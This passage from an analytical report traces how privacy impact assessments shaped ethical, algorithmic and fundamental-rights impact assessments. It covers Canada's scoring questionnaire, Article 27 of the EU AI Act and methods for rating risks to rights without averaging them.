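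The analyst compares each level with a checklist of values and then judges how important and how likely each problem is. According to Nielsen and colleagues, Brey's way of anticipating problems draws on futures studies and technology assessment. They think it suits an earlier stage than Wright's framework, which works better once a design exists and people know where they will use it. Brey co-wrote this comparison, but the point is fair because many of Wright's questions, such as whether a service will cost more in rural areas, are impossible to answer before there is a service.

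DIODE is the most useful of the three for testing the claim of descent. It comes from the ethics panel of BCS, the professional body for IT in Britain, which kept receiving questions about new technologies and thought that the people asking should learn to answer them. Harris, Duquenoy and colleagues, in *Ethical Assessment of New Technologies*, explain that the name stands for its five stages:

1. **Define questions:** say what the technology or project is and which ethical questions it raises.
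2. **Issues analysis:** identify the people affected, consult them where appropriate, and examine the risks and rewards.
3. **Options evaluation:** consider the choices, which usually include going ahead with safeguards.
4. **Decision determination:** state the decision and the reasons for it, after another look at the interests of minorities.
5. **Explanations dissemination:** tell people about the decision, publicly if possible.

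Users assess either a technology in the abstract, as a government or a university might, or one application of it, as a company might. The company first checks whether anyone has recently assessed the underlying technology. This could avoid a lot of repeated work, and it resembles the Dutch practice of sharing one DPIA of Microsoft's software among many institutions.

DIODE resembles a PIA in its early start, checklist, consultation, safeguards and published decision, but its designers trace it to other sources. They took its ethical concerns from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the EU's Charter, and its method from the way organisations make strategic decisions. The existing methods they describe looking at include health technology assessment and social impact assessment, but not PIAs.

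A shared sequence of steps is weak evidence that one kind of assessment was derived from another, because anyone who examines a decision carefully is likely to define it, ask who it affects, consider the options and explain the choice. An acknowledgement, such as Wright's references to the British handbook, is better evidence, as is the involvement of the same people in both.

By that standard, Wright's framework descends from the PIA, but also from technology assessment and medical ethics. SATORI's link to the PIA is less direct. Wright helped to develop SATORI, which adapted its definition of ethical impact assessment from his later work. SIENNA's link is even less direct, since Brey and colleagues call the SATORI version their main starting point and combine it with Brey's own approach. They place their work in two traditions, the ethics of technology and "responsible research and innovation",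 an EU policy of aligning research with society's values.

### Trials, and a proposal for a common framework

There is less evidence that these tools work than there is for PIAs. Wright reports no trial of his framework, and he is guessing when he suggests that it could have spared Google the trouble over Buzz.

Harris and colleagues ran early tests of DIODE on case studies. They report mostly favourable feedback, particularly on the thinking behind the method. But all the testers had some grounding in business ethics, and several doubted that people without it could teach themselves to use DIODE. This is a serious problem because DIODE was meant to let technologists do the work without an ethicist. The designers responded by preparing more guidance and planning tests with a wider group.

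SIENNA ran the largest trial. Its researchers used a draft of the procedure in big ethical studies of three fields (AI and robotics, human enhancement, and human genomics), then revised it based on what they learned. This was an advance because, according to Brey and colleagues, few methods for analysing new technologies exist and most have had little testing on real cases. The trial shows that trained researchers can use the procedure on very different subjects. Testing whether it reveals problems they would otherwise miss would require comparing them with a similar team working without it.

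Wuyts's experiments with LINDDUN, in which student teams found just over half of the known privacy threats, could be a model for such a comparison. Ethical issues would be harder to test, because the researchers would first need to agree on which issues a good team should find. Even without that agreement, they could give the same project to several teams and see how much the teams' lists of issues overlap.

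The most recent proposal comes from TechEthos, another EU project, which studied brain technologies, climate engineering and extended reality (such as virtual reality). The project's *Enhancement of ethical frameworks and outline of detailed ethics framework* (2023) reviews the existing tools. In *An Ethical Framework for Emerging Technologies*, Bhalla, Brooks and colleagues (2025) then argued for combining the best parts of these tools into one framework, the TechEthos Anticipatory Ethics Model (TEAeM).

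They argue that most existing tools suit only some technologies, or assess a technology at a single moment without considering how it may develop. They therefore combine three approaches. They take consultation with stakeholders from Wright's framework, and scenarios and "backcasting" from futures studies. Backcasting means choosing a desirable future and working back to the steps that would lead there. The analysis of values comes from ATE Plus, a 2023 revision of Brey's approach, which also examines the stories people tell about a technology, such as "the rich get richer".

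TEAeM has eleven elements, which users can take in almost any order. These include describing the technology, identifying values and principles, carrying out an impact assessment, imagining alternative futures, staying in contact with developers and turning the findings into design questions. The project's researchers shaped the model partly by interviewing experts, writing scenarios and having members of the public play a specially designed game at science centres and similar organisations in six countries. The values that emerged included transparency, fairness, safety, privacy and responsibility, nearly all of which are also in Wright's framework.

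The case for a common framework is reasonable, since a developer faced with a dozen overlapping methods may well use none of them. But some of the criticism of the older tools is out of date. Bhalla and colleagues object that ethical impact assessment does not account for new technologies and only investigates what people already know about a technology under development. That describes Palm and Hansson's position, which Wright quotes with approval, but not SATORI, which had already added foresight methods to Wright's framework in 2017. Bhalla and colleagues also treat SATORI's adoption of the framework as a sign that the framework is effective, but adoption shows only that a group of experts agreed to recommend it.

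The flexible order lets a team return to an earlier question when the technology changes, but a reviewer can spot omissions much more easily when the steps are fixed, as SATORI's six are.

In one part of TEAeM, the team considers the harm of *not* using a technology. If nobody removes carbon dioxide from the air, for example, people may suffer more from climate change than they would from the removal. Wright had included a question about the consequences of not proceeding, but TEAeM makes this a separate task. It is a useful correction to methods that focus mostly on reasons to hesitate, though a developer could also use it to make any delay sound dangerous.

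In the other, the team checks at set times whether the assessment has had any effect, for instance whether developers have changed their practices. Bhalla and colleagues say they don't know how effective TEAeM is, because nobody has tested or adopted it. If the first teams to use it record the design before they start and run this check afterwards, they could produce before-and-after evidence, which is scarce even for PIAs.

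## How did it shape the assessment of algorithms and AI systems?

Since about 2018, governments, regulators and researchers have designed assessments for algorithms and AI systems that follow much the same sequence of steps as a PIA. As with DIODE, this similarity is weak evidence that they were based on the PIA. Some draw more on environmental assessment or human rights practice. The PIA's influence is clearest in EU law.

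### Several ancestors

An algorithmic impact assessment examines how an automated decision system affects people and society. In April 2018, the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, published an early and influential proposal, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018). It called for public agencies to review a system before acquiring it and to disclose it to the public. A comment period would follow, then a period for challenges based on due process, meaning fair treatment by the state. The agency would have to renew the assessment later.

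Reisman, Schultz and colleagues call this "similar to an environmental impact assessment" in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Report*, a summary on the institute's website. The resemblance is closest in the comment and challenge periods, which give outsiders a fixed opportunity to object. In most PIAs, by contrast, the organisation decides whether to consult anyone. But environmental assessment may not have been the only model. According to Data & Society's *Measuring Justice*, algorithmic impact assessments also build on human rights and privacy assessments.

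The Human Impact Assessment for Technology, proposed in February 2020, was also meant to follow the model of environmental impact assessment, according to Brogan's Imperial College London news article, *As humanity's relationship with AI grows, experts call for protective framework*. The researchers who proposed it wanted governments to predict how new digital technologies would affect society and individual wellbeing, including privacy and autonomy, and to establish who is responsible when things go wrong. One of their examples is an AI assistant that telephones a restaurant in a realistic human voice, which raises the questions of whether the person who answers has a right to know that the caller is a machine and who has to consent before anyone saves the conversation.

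*Advancing impact assessment for intelligent systems*, by Calvo, Peters and Cave, is more cautious than the news article. It describes environmental assessment as only a "partial blueprint" and adds that data protection and algorithmic assessments can contribute.

In Europe, the main AI assessment to grow out of the PIA is the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which the EU AI Act requires of certain organisations before they use a high-risk AI system. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin, has played a leading role in developing a method for it. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) traces the FRIA to the PIA and its legal successor, the DPIA, and to the human rights impact assessment. In a human rights impact assessment, a mining company might study how a new mine would affect the homes, water and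 livelihoods of people nearby.

Human rights impact assessment grew with the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights of 2011, under which companies should identify, prevent and account for their harm to people's rights. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) describes similar origins for the FRIA and also mentions the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large online platforms to assess "systemic risks" to rights and society.

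| Assessment | Main model | Connection with the PIA |
|---|---|---|
| AI Now's algorithmic impact assessment | Environmental assessment | Probably one of several influences |
| Human Impact Assessment for Technology | Environmental assessment, in part | Its designers list data protection assessments as a contributor |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Unnamed "best practices" | The same government body issued PIA guidelines, and a completed PIA counts as a safeguard |
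| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Human rights assessment and the DPIA | Direct, and written into the law |

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada was among the first countries to make algorithmic impact assessments compulsory. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2019 *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires the senior official responsible for a federal programme to complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before an automated decision system goes into production. This requirement also applies to software that only helps an official decide.

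The assessment is an online questionnaire. In the version of May 2026, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, officials answer 65 questions about risk, which produce a "raw impact score" of up to 169 points. Another 41 questions, about safeguards, produce a mitigation score of up to 77. The level depends on the raw impact score as a percentage of its maximum, after a possible deduction for mitigation:

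| Level | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little to no impact | 0 to 25 per cent |
| II | Moderate impact | 26 to 50 per cent |
| III | High impact | 51 to 75 per cent |
| IV | Very high impact | 76 to 100 per cent |

If the mitigation score is at least 80 per cent of its maximum, the department deducts 15 per cent from the raw score. Otherwise it deducts nothing.

Suppose a department wants software to recommend which applicants should receive a disability benefit. The points in this example are invented, but the maximums are the real ones:

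| Area | What officials describe | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, legal authority, people served | 11 | 22 |
| System | What it does and who built it | 8 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs and whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The kind of decision | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health, income and the environment, and whether they can be reversed | 32 | 52 |
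| Data | Personal information, security and measures against bias | 28 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | | **96** | **169** |

A raw score of 96 out of 169 is 57 per cent, which puts the system at level III. The department can deduct 15 per cent of the raw score only if it has at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points. The deduction lowers the score to 81.6, or 48 per cent of the maximum, which moves the system to level II.

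A single safeguard can therefore change the level, while many others may make no difference. A department that goes from 20 mitigation points to 60 has presumably made its system much safer, but its score stays the same. Even when the deduction applies, it can move a system from level III to level II only if the raw score is below about 59 per cent, and a system with the maximum raw score would still be at 85 per cent, well inside level IV.

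Consultation is worth up to 10 of the 77 mitigation points, up from 2 of 46 in an older version of the tool. A department that consults nobody can still get 67 points, or 87 per cent, from its other safeguards and qualify for the deduction.

The Secretariat tells officials who do not know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This is prudent for questions about safeguards, because the department gets no credit for something it cannot confirm. But for questions about risk, it means that a department that knows little about its supplier's algorithm may get a lower impact score than one that has investigated the same algorithm and found problems.

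Departments complete the questionnaire at the beginning of the design phase and again before production, to check that the answers describe the system they built. They publish the second version, and must review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. PIAs follow a similar process, but the questionnaire does not replace one. Officials are told to consult their privacy office, and they can report a completed PIA as one of their safeguards.

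### What the Canadian levels require

The level determines which safeguards the directive demands. When it took effect in 2019, the requirements included these:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | One expert or more | One expert or more | Two experts or more |
| Notice to the public | None | A plain-language notice | Documentation of how the system works | The same as level III |
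| Final decision | Software may decide | Software may decide | A person | A person |
| Explanation of a refusal | General, such as a list of common questions | On request | With the decision | With the decision |
| Permission to operate | No special approval | No special approval | The head of the department | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Under the 2019 rules, the one mitigation point in the benefits example would determine whether the software could refuse a disabled applicant without an official reviewing the case. The Secretariat has since revised the directive, but the requirements for peer review and human involvement still become stricter as the level rises.

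Under a 2025 guide from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the experts who carry out the peer review can come from government, universities, civil society organisations or private companies, and must have a security clearance or be able to get one. The guide also recommends involving people from the affected groups where possible. Such a review is a stronger outside check than most PIAs receive, although the department still chooses the reviewer.

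The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* put one system, which handles employment insurance work, at level I, the lowest level. Its raw score was 30, and its mitigation score of 29 was too low to earn a deduction from the raw score. At level I, the system needed no peer review or public notice. But the department's answers are public, so an outsider who thinks 30 is too low can look for the answer the department got wrong.

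Unlike the residual scores in a DPIA, Canada's levels determine how much further work a department must do, so they work more like a threshold assessment with four possible outcomes. Doing that work does not lower the level, which changes only if the department completes a new assessment with updated information. Even level IV does not prohibit the department from using the system.

### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

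The AI Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops an AI system or has it developed, from the *deployer*, which uses it. The duty to carry out a FRIA falls on deployers. This follows the logic of the PIA, since the same product can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. But most deployers are exempt. The EU AI Act's *Article 27* applies only to high-risk systems, which the Act lists by area of use in an annex, and only to these deployers:

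- public bodies;
- private organisations that provide public services, such as a company running a hospital;
- banks and others that use AI to judge whether people are creditworthy;
- insurers that use AI to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance.

Systems for running critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, are excluded. An ordinary company that uses AI to sort job applications is also excluded, even though the Act classes recruitment software as high-risk. The company may still need a DPIA.

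The school in the canteen example shows how differently the two laws choose their targets. Its face recognition tills needed a DPIA because of the likely risk to pupils, but they probably would not have needed a FRIA. The Act's list covers *remote* biometric identification, which works without people's active involvement, and the pupils would have looked into the camera on purpose. Suppose, however, that the school, which is a public body, buys software that watches pupils through webcams during exams and flags possible cheating. That use is on the list, so the school has to assess it. Article 27 requires six elements:

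| Required element | The school's answer |
|---|---|
| The processes in which the deployer will use the system | Exams that pupils take on school computers |
| The period and frequency of use | Two weeks in January and five in summer, every year |
| The people and groups likely to be affected | All candidates, especially those with tics or poor eyesight |
| The specific risks of harm to them | The software mistakes a tic for a glance at hidden notes, and the school accuses an honest pupil |
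| Human oversight | A teacher watches the recording before anyone speaks to the pupil |
| What the deployer will do if harm occurs, including internal governance and complaints | A pupil can appeal to the deputy head, who can restore the mark and suspend the software |

The third and fourth elements improve on the DPIA. The school has to consider what could happen to each particular group, and a general statement that false alarms are rare is not enough. It must also take into account the information that the provider is required to supply about the system's limits.

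None of the six elements is a test of necessity, though. The school could complete all six without considering whether a teacher walking around the room would do just as well, which was the question that ended its plan for the canteen. The list also does not require the school to consult the pupils. The last element is oddly worded for an impact assessment, because it covers measures for when a risk has become a harm.

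A DPIA can fill the first of these gaps. The exam software processes personal data about children and monitors them systematically, so the school will almost certainly have to do a DPIA, which must cover necessity and proportionality. In the 2024 wording of the Act, which Mantelero quotes, a FRIA "shall complement" a DPIA that already meets some of the requirements. Another published wording of Article 27 is more practical, as it allows the deployer to refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA or copy them into the FRIA. The school could therefore reuse its description of the software and the video recordings, and spend its time on discrimination and pupils' education.

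The duty applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider, but it has to update the information when any element of the assessment changes. Reuse is sensible if ten schools in one town buy the same software for the same exams. Relying on the provider's assessment is riskier, because the provider knows the product but doesn't know the pupils.

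After the assessment, the deployer notifies the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises AI systems, and sends it the completed template. Systems that an authority has allowed in exceptional circumstances, such as a threat to public security, are exempt. Otherwise the deployer must notify the authority whatever the result, so it can't keep its assessment from the regulator by scoring its risks low, as an organisation can under the GDPR. But Article 27 doesn't make the deployer wait for a reply, and an authority that receives thousands of forms with no deadline for reading them may read only a few.

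### The Commission's draft template

Deployers will have to comply from 2 December 2027, after the EU postponed the deadline in the Digital Omnibus on AI. On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft of the template they will use. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, its AI Office developed the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The draft follows the structure of Article 27 and uses questions to guide deployers through its elements. An explanatory notice covers who has to carry out a FRIA and when, and how the deployer's duty relates to the provider's obligations.

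The draft is open for comment until 15 January 2027. The AI Office has also invited deployers to test it on one of their own systems, with applications due by 4 December 2026. If too many apply, it has promised to select a balance of sectors, sizes and countries. The trial could show which questions people misunderstand. It would be weaker evidence of whether the form prevents harm, because the testers are volunteers and are likely to be more careful than the average deployer.

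The final template will be compulsory, unlike the EDPB's template for DPIAs. The Commission also plans an automated version on its AI Act website. A common form will make thousands of assessments easier to compare. An authority could find every school that uses the same exam software and check whether they all expect the same problems. But if the form omits something important, every deployer's assessment in the EU will have the same gap.

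Many deployers will need the help. The EU rights agency, FRA, interviewed providers, deployers and experts in several countries and found that many people working with high-risk AI don't know how to assess these risks systematically.

### Two ways of rating rights

Article 27 requires a deployer to identify risks but does not specify how to rate them. Two European bodies have published rating methods, one for organisations that use AI and one for researchers applying for EU funding.

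The Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, developed a model for fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs) with a network of data protection officers. APDCAT (2025) describes a methodology, a template and four use cases. The authority presented the model to the Catalan parliament in January 2025. It called the model the first such methodology in Europe to have been applied to specific cases. One of its officials said that Croatia, Brazil and the Basque Country were using it as a reference by the end of that year.

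On 7 October 2026 the authority released free software for the model. Rijo (2026) describes its six steps in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*. The user enters the project's details, describes the system and selects the rights it may affect. Each selected right gets four ratings. The user then adds mitigations, and the program recalculates the residual risk. All the data stays on the user's computer, which may encourage honest answers. APDCAT warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters.

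Mantelero (2026) sets out the other method in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, an advice note for applicants to Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, and for the experts who review the ethics of their proposals. The note is not official EU guidance and creates no obligations, but it may still have practical force. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that under the note's checklist, reviewers should ask for an assessment if a proposal has none. He also points out that the websites cited in the note were last consulted in the first half of 2024, so it does not reflect the AI Act's new dates.

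| | Catalan tool | Method for EU-funded research |
|---|---|---|
| Main users | Organisations about to use an AI system | Research applicants and ethics reviewers |
| Form | A desktop program that produces a report | A template, a reviewers' checklist and a case study |
| What the user rates | Each affected right, with four ratings | Each affected right, by likelihood and severity |
| Scale | Four levels | Low, medium, high or very high, with no numeric score |
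| Who may read the result | The market surveillance authority, where Article 27 applies | The ethics panel |

Mantelero both led the working group behind the Catalan model and wrote the research note, so the agreement between the two is not independent evidence that the method is right.

In both methods, the user considers how probable the harm is, how many people it could reach, how grave it would be, and how much effort it would take to overcome it. In the *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en Xarxa, the Catalan network of data protection officers, for example, the team uses one table to combine probability and exposure into likelihood, another to combine gravity and effort into severity, and a third to combine likelihood and severity into the overall risk.

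A DPIA rates risks by likelihood and severity. The form's other considerations resemble those in the UN's Guiding Principles, where the severity of an abuse depends on its scale, how many people it affects and whether it can be put right. The form therefore has features of both predecessors that Mantelero describes.

The exam software could affect pupils' right not to suffer discrimination. The school thinks it very probable that the program will flag pupils with tics. A wrongful accusation of cheating is grave, and clearing a pupil's name could take months. Exposure is harder to rate. Only four of the 1,200 pupils have tics, but the software could flag all four, so the school will rate exposure as low if it considers all pupils and as very high if it considers only those with tics. The second rating is better here, because the right exists to protect people in a minority.

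Using words such as "high" doesn't remove the problem with multiplying ranks in a DPIA, because someone still has to decide whether low probability and very high exposure make a medium or a high likelihood. But the table shows that choice in a single cell, where critics can find it, and words avoid the false precision of a risk score such as 2.7.

### Why rights should not be averaged

Suppose the school finishes its ratings. Discrimination is a very high risk. The risks to education and private life are medium, and those to data protection and freedom of expression are low. A manager who wants a single figure turns the four levels into the numbers 1 to 4 and takes the average:

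(4 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1) ÷ 5 = 2

The system now looks like a medium risk, and the summary no longer mentions the pupils with tics. The manager can lower the figure further without changing the software. If the team adds three more rights that the software hardly affects, each rated 1, the assessment becomes longer and seems more thorough, but the average falls to about 1.6 and the system looks safer.

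Mantelero objects to more than the arithmetic of averaging, because each right protects a different interest, and often different people. Averaging lets the software's respect for everyone's freedom of expression offset the harm to a boy who has lost his exam mark because of a tic, although it does nothing to compensate him.

Rights can still give way to each other. European law allows limits on many rights if they are necessary and proportionate, and the school could argue that honest candidates also have an interest in fair exams. But it has to argue openly for a particular limit on a particular right, and using an average decides the matter without that argument.

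Without a total score, it is harder to compare two products or to tell a board in one line whether a project is safe. A simple solution is to report the highest rating and the right it applies to. "Very high, for discrimination" is nearly as short as "medium" and much more useful to someone who has to decide what to fix.

Adding up points, as Canada does, has a similar effect. Mantelero has criticised an earlier version of the Canadian tool, and the current scoring is also open to criticism. The 20 questions about impact are together worth 52 of the 169 points. A system that scored the maximum for both impact and the kind of decision, but nothing in any other area, would get 60 points, or 36 per cent, which would put it at level II, "moderate impact". No real system would score like this, since software with severe effects usually has complicated data and algorithms too. But a simple program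 that did great harm to one right could end up at a lower level than a complicated one that did moderate harm to several.

### Joining the two assessments

Mantelero also argues against leaving the assessment of rights to the DPIA. A DPIA formally covers rights such as freedom of expression, but he writes in the research note that, in practice, assessors justify their decisions in data protection terms, which obscures their reasoning about other rights. According to Rijo's article on the note, Mantelero bases this on an analysis of how organisations carry out DPIAs.

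The exam software shows how that could happen. An assessor thinking in terms of data protection would probably record the false alarms under "accuracy" and propose better cameras. One who started from the right to education would ask what happens to a pupil in the weeks before an appeal, and might conclude that the school should never withhold a mark because the software flagged a pupil.

Doing the two assessments separately duplicates work, as it does with privacy and ethical assessments. APDCAT has said that the network is integrating them to reduce the burden, and the combined Catalan template is the result. The template opens with shared sections on the project, the data, the AI system and the organisations involved. The team then checks whether each assessment is compulsory. Early on, it also considers whether it could get the same results by less intrusive means, such as synthetic data.

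The DPIA takes up about 40 of the template's 64 pages, and the FRIA takes up the last five. The difference is partly deliberate, because the Catalan model was meant to avoid long checklists. The FRIA pages consist mainly of a planning questionnaire and the rating tables, so a team has to do most of the analysis itself. But a team that fills in the form in order will reach discrimination and education only on page 60, after long sections on deletion, portability and security controls. Starting with the FRIA would be better for a team that wants to take rights other than data protection seriously.

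### UNESCO, the Council of Europe and ISO

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, published its ethical impact assessment in 2023 to help governments apply its recommendation on the ethics of AI. It is designed especially for officials buying an AI system. Its main addition is making the assessment part of public procurement, when a government can still choose another supplier or a solution without AI. Like Wright's framework, it consists largely of questions grouped under ethical principles, and it gives sustainability and public understanding of AI their own headings.

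In November 2024 the Council of Europe, which has 46 member states and is separate from the EU, adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It extends assessment beyond human rights to the other two. An AI system that floods an election campaign with false stories can damage democracy even if no individual voter can show that it violated their rights. The team first examines the context and decides whether a full assessment is worthwhile. If it is, the team holds consultations, assesses risks and impacts, and plans how to mitigate them, repeating the work as circumstances change. Governments can use the method to help meet their obligations under the Council's AI treaty, but it is not binding.

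ISO/IEC 42005, which the two main international standards bodies published in 2025, is guidance for any organisation that develops or uses AI. It links assessments to ordinary management by having a company decide who carries them out, who approves them, which uses are sensitive enough to need more scrutiny, and how the results feed into its other procedures for managing AI. The company also has to consider both the intended use and foreseeable misuse. For a company that already does DPIAs, the most practical part is probably the advice on coordinating the AI assessment with its other required assessments.

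## What does not carry over when the subject is wider than privacy?

An organisation that already does DPIAs has good reasons to reuse the method for other kinds of harm. Describing a project, working out who it could hurt and changing it before launch makes sense whether the harm is a leaked file or an unfairly refused loan. Staff also know the routine, and somebody already has the job of signing the result.

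A DPIA already covers more than privacy, at least in principle. Pandit and Rintamäki (2025) report in *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* that 22 of the 25 high-risk uses listed in the AI Act require a DPIA, and the other three sometimes do. They identify 18 kinds of information that a DPIA needs, such as the purpose, the people affected and the scale, and reuse much of this for the FRIA. The FRIA also needs some facts of its own, which for an automated passport gate would include whether the immigration officer in charge can overrule the machine and whether passengers know how it is judging them.

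Reusing the facts is the easy part. It is harder to reuse the judgements that a team makes from them.

### A standard to assess against

A privacy assessor can draw on the fair information practices, a statute and many years of decisions by regulators and courts. If a school keeps face templates for five years after pupils leave, the assessor can name the rule the school is breaking. No similar rule sets how much human contact a care home must keep when it installs sensors, although isolation is one of the headings in Wright's framework. Two careful teams could reach opposite conclusions about the sensors, and a reviewer would have no agreed basis for saying either was wrong.

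Even people who assess legal rights have this difficulty. In *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, one participant who had carried out a FRIA said "there is no accepted methodology". Another thought risks to human rights were even harder to measure than risks to data protection. The European Commission has since drafted its template, but Article 27 still does not specify a rating method.

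The EU has a standard for assessing effects beyond privacy, its Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter is binding law and covers discrimination, education and free expression as well as privacy. Pandit and Rintamäki interpret the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) as an assessment of harm to the rights in the Charter. Privacy law also depends on judgement, for example in deciding whether a football club "needs" data about its members' faces.

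However, the Charter covers more rights than one team can easily assess. *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that earlier assessments covered one right or a group of related rights, while a FRIA presumably has to consider all of them, for people in very different situations. A data protection officer may know one of the Charter's fifty articles on rights well but have little experience with the rest.

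One shortcut is to estimate the risk that a system will break its legal obligations. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) describes this as assessing rights only indirectly, and argues that a direct assessment is possible. Direct assessment is worth the extra effort, because a school could find that its exam software breaks no specific rule and still not know how a false accusation of cheating would affect a pupil.

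The Charter helps less with harms that no law addresses, such as a child's embarrassment when the till beeps. For these harms, an organisation can't claim to have passed a test that everyone accepts, but it can still state which standard it has chosen and why, so that others can dispute the choice.

### A boundary around the project

The school's team could limit its assessment to the canteen and follow the data used there. The maker of a general-purpose language model can't limit its assessment in this way, because customers will use the model for tasks nobody at the company has thought of.

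Privacy assessors face a milder version of this problem. One of the interviewed professionals described an email system connected to 50 business processes, which made it hard to decide where its DPIA should stop.

The usual solution is to assess each use of a technology rather than the technology as a whole. The AI Act does this by making the deployer responsible for the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). For example, a hospital that wants to use a language model to summarise patients' notes can say who the patients are, what harm a wrong summary could cause and which doctor will check the summaries.

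But the hospital can't retrain the model. Another participant called this a "power imbalance", because deployers have to carry out the assessment but may not be able to fix the problems they find in a more powerful company's product. The Dutch government got Microsoft to make changes because it was a huge customer, which most deployers are not.

Some harms also appear only when many uses of a technology are added together. Suppose every large employer in a city buys the same recruitment software, and it marks down people with a gap in their work history. An applicant rejected by one employer will meet the same software at the others, but each employer's assessment might describe the risk as modest because the applicant can apply elsewhere. No single employer can see the combined effect, so somebody has to study the technology across its uses.

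### Clarke's technological impact assessment

Roger Clarke, whose definition of the PIA is among the most widely used, describes a broader assessment in *Technological Impact Assessment* (2026). It examines a technology's economic, psychological, social, political and environmental consequences to guide policy makers. Clarke considers it far more challenging than a PIA, and argues that technologies, cultures and motives vary too much for any single method or template to suit every case.

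In place of a method he offers a planning framework. It has twelve elements, which a team works through to design its own study:

| Group | Elements | What the team has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Purpose; the technology | Who the study is for, and how broadly to define the technology |
| Factors | Stakeholders; socio-technical analysis; socio-political analysis; possible trajectories; domains of application; culture | Who is affected, how people might use or subvert the technology, who has power over it, how it may develop, where people may apply it, and whose values it may offend |
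| Features | Deliverables; way of working; research techniques; policy analysis | What to publish, who takes part, how to study effects that have not happened yet, and whether to discuss policy |

The team also chooses one of three ways of working: experts run the study and invite comments, anyone interested takes part throughout, or opposing sides hold a structured debate. If the opposing sides can't agree, the team publishes the evidence and arguments for each interpretation. A PIA has no equivalent, since it normally ends in one report with one set of recommendations.

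An education ministry using the framework to study face recognition in schools would first decide whether "face recognition" includes software that claims to read pupils' moods. It would then consider how a system bought for lunch might later be used for attendance and exams, a question individual schools have little reason to study. Clarke warns that surveys and observation are of limited use for new technologies, because there is little to observe and little reliable information to ask people about. The ministry would probably have to rely on scenarios, role-playing or simulations.

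The framework doesn't remove the boundary problem. Clarke's definition refers to "particular applications" of a technology in particular contexts, so the ministry would still have to choose which uses to study, and it could miss an important one. But the framework would give the ministry an explicit step for thinking about uses that the promoters don't mention.

Flexibility also makes an assessment harder to check. If a team leaves out the socio-political analysis, a reviewer can't easily tell whether it was irrelevant or inconvenient. The Spanish regulator could fine FC Barcelona because the GDPR sets minimum contents for a DPIA, but it would be much harder to fine anyone for choosing poorly from a list of planning elements. Clarke's framework therefore suits a parliament or a research group better than a company with a legal duty to carry out an assessment. He demonstrates it with one simple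 worked example, so its value in a real study is still unknown.

### Harms that cannot be added up

Clarke notes that these studies generally have to compare things with no common scale. One of the interviewed professionals made a similar complaint about privacy alone, saying that a project's benefits go to some people and its harms to others, and that the two can't be compared. Adding more values makes this worse. For example, time saved in an airport queue can't be measured against a wrongful arrest.

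Mantelero objects to averaging the ratings of different rights. In his approach, the team first rates the risk to each right separately, and only then weighs the rights that conflict. The team has to decide which interest should prevail, and can't simply choose the one with the higher risk rating.

Mantelero suggests showing the ratings on a radial graph, with a spoke for each right. For the school's exam software, the spoke for discrimination would reach 4 and the other four would reach only 1 or 2, so the worst problem would be obvious. But readers may judge the graph by the area of the shape, which would then act as the single total that Mantelero wanted to avoid. The area also depends on the order of the spokes. It is almost a third larger if the two rights rated 2 are next to discrimination than if the two rated 1 are.

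*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) also argues that measured risk and harm to rights are "not at odds". On its reading of the Act, an assessor has to weigh the potential harm to rights against the system's purpose, which may be a public interest or a company's freedom to do business, and the Act doesn't presume that the rights of the people affected always take priority.

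All this assumes that someone weighs the trade-offs, but most of the professionals interviewed had no method for doing so. One recommended adding a trade-off matrix to the assessment and discussing it in a separate session with people from different groups. This seems a proportionate remedy, because the participants would have to say openly who gains and who loses. The objection rules out a single score, but an assessment does not need one.

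### Who decides what counts as an impact?

The most far-reaching criticism is in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, where Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) distinguish harms from "impacts". A harm is what happens to people, while an impact is a stand-in for harm that an organisation can measure and be held responsible for. In an environmental assessment, for example, a chemist estimates how much a factory will add to the pollution in a river but does not measure the harm, such as a sick child or a ruined crop. Measuring impacts works only as long as they correspond to harms. Metcalf and colleagues mention levels of lead exposure that regulators once considered safe but that turned out to damage children's development.

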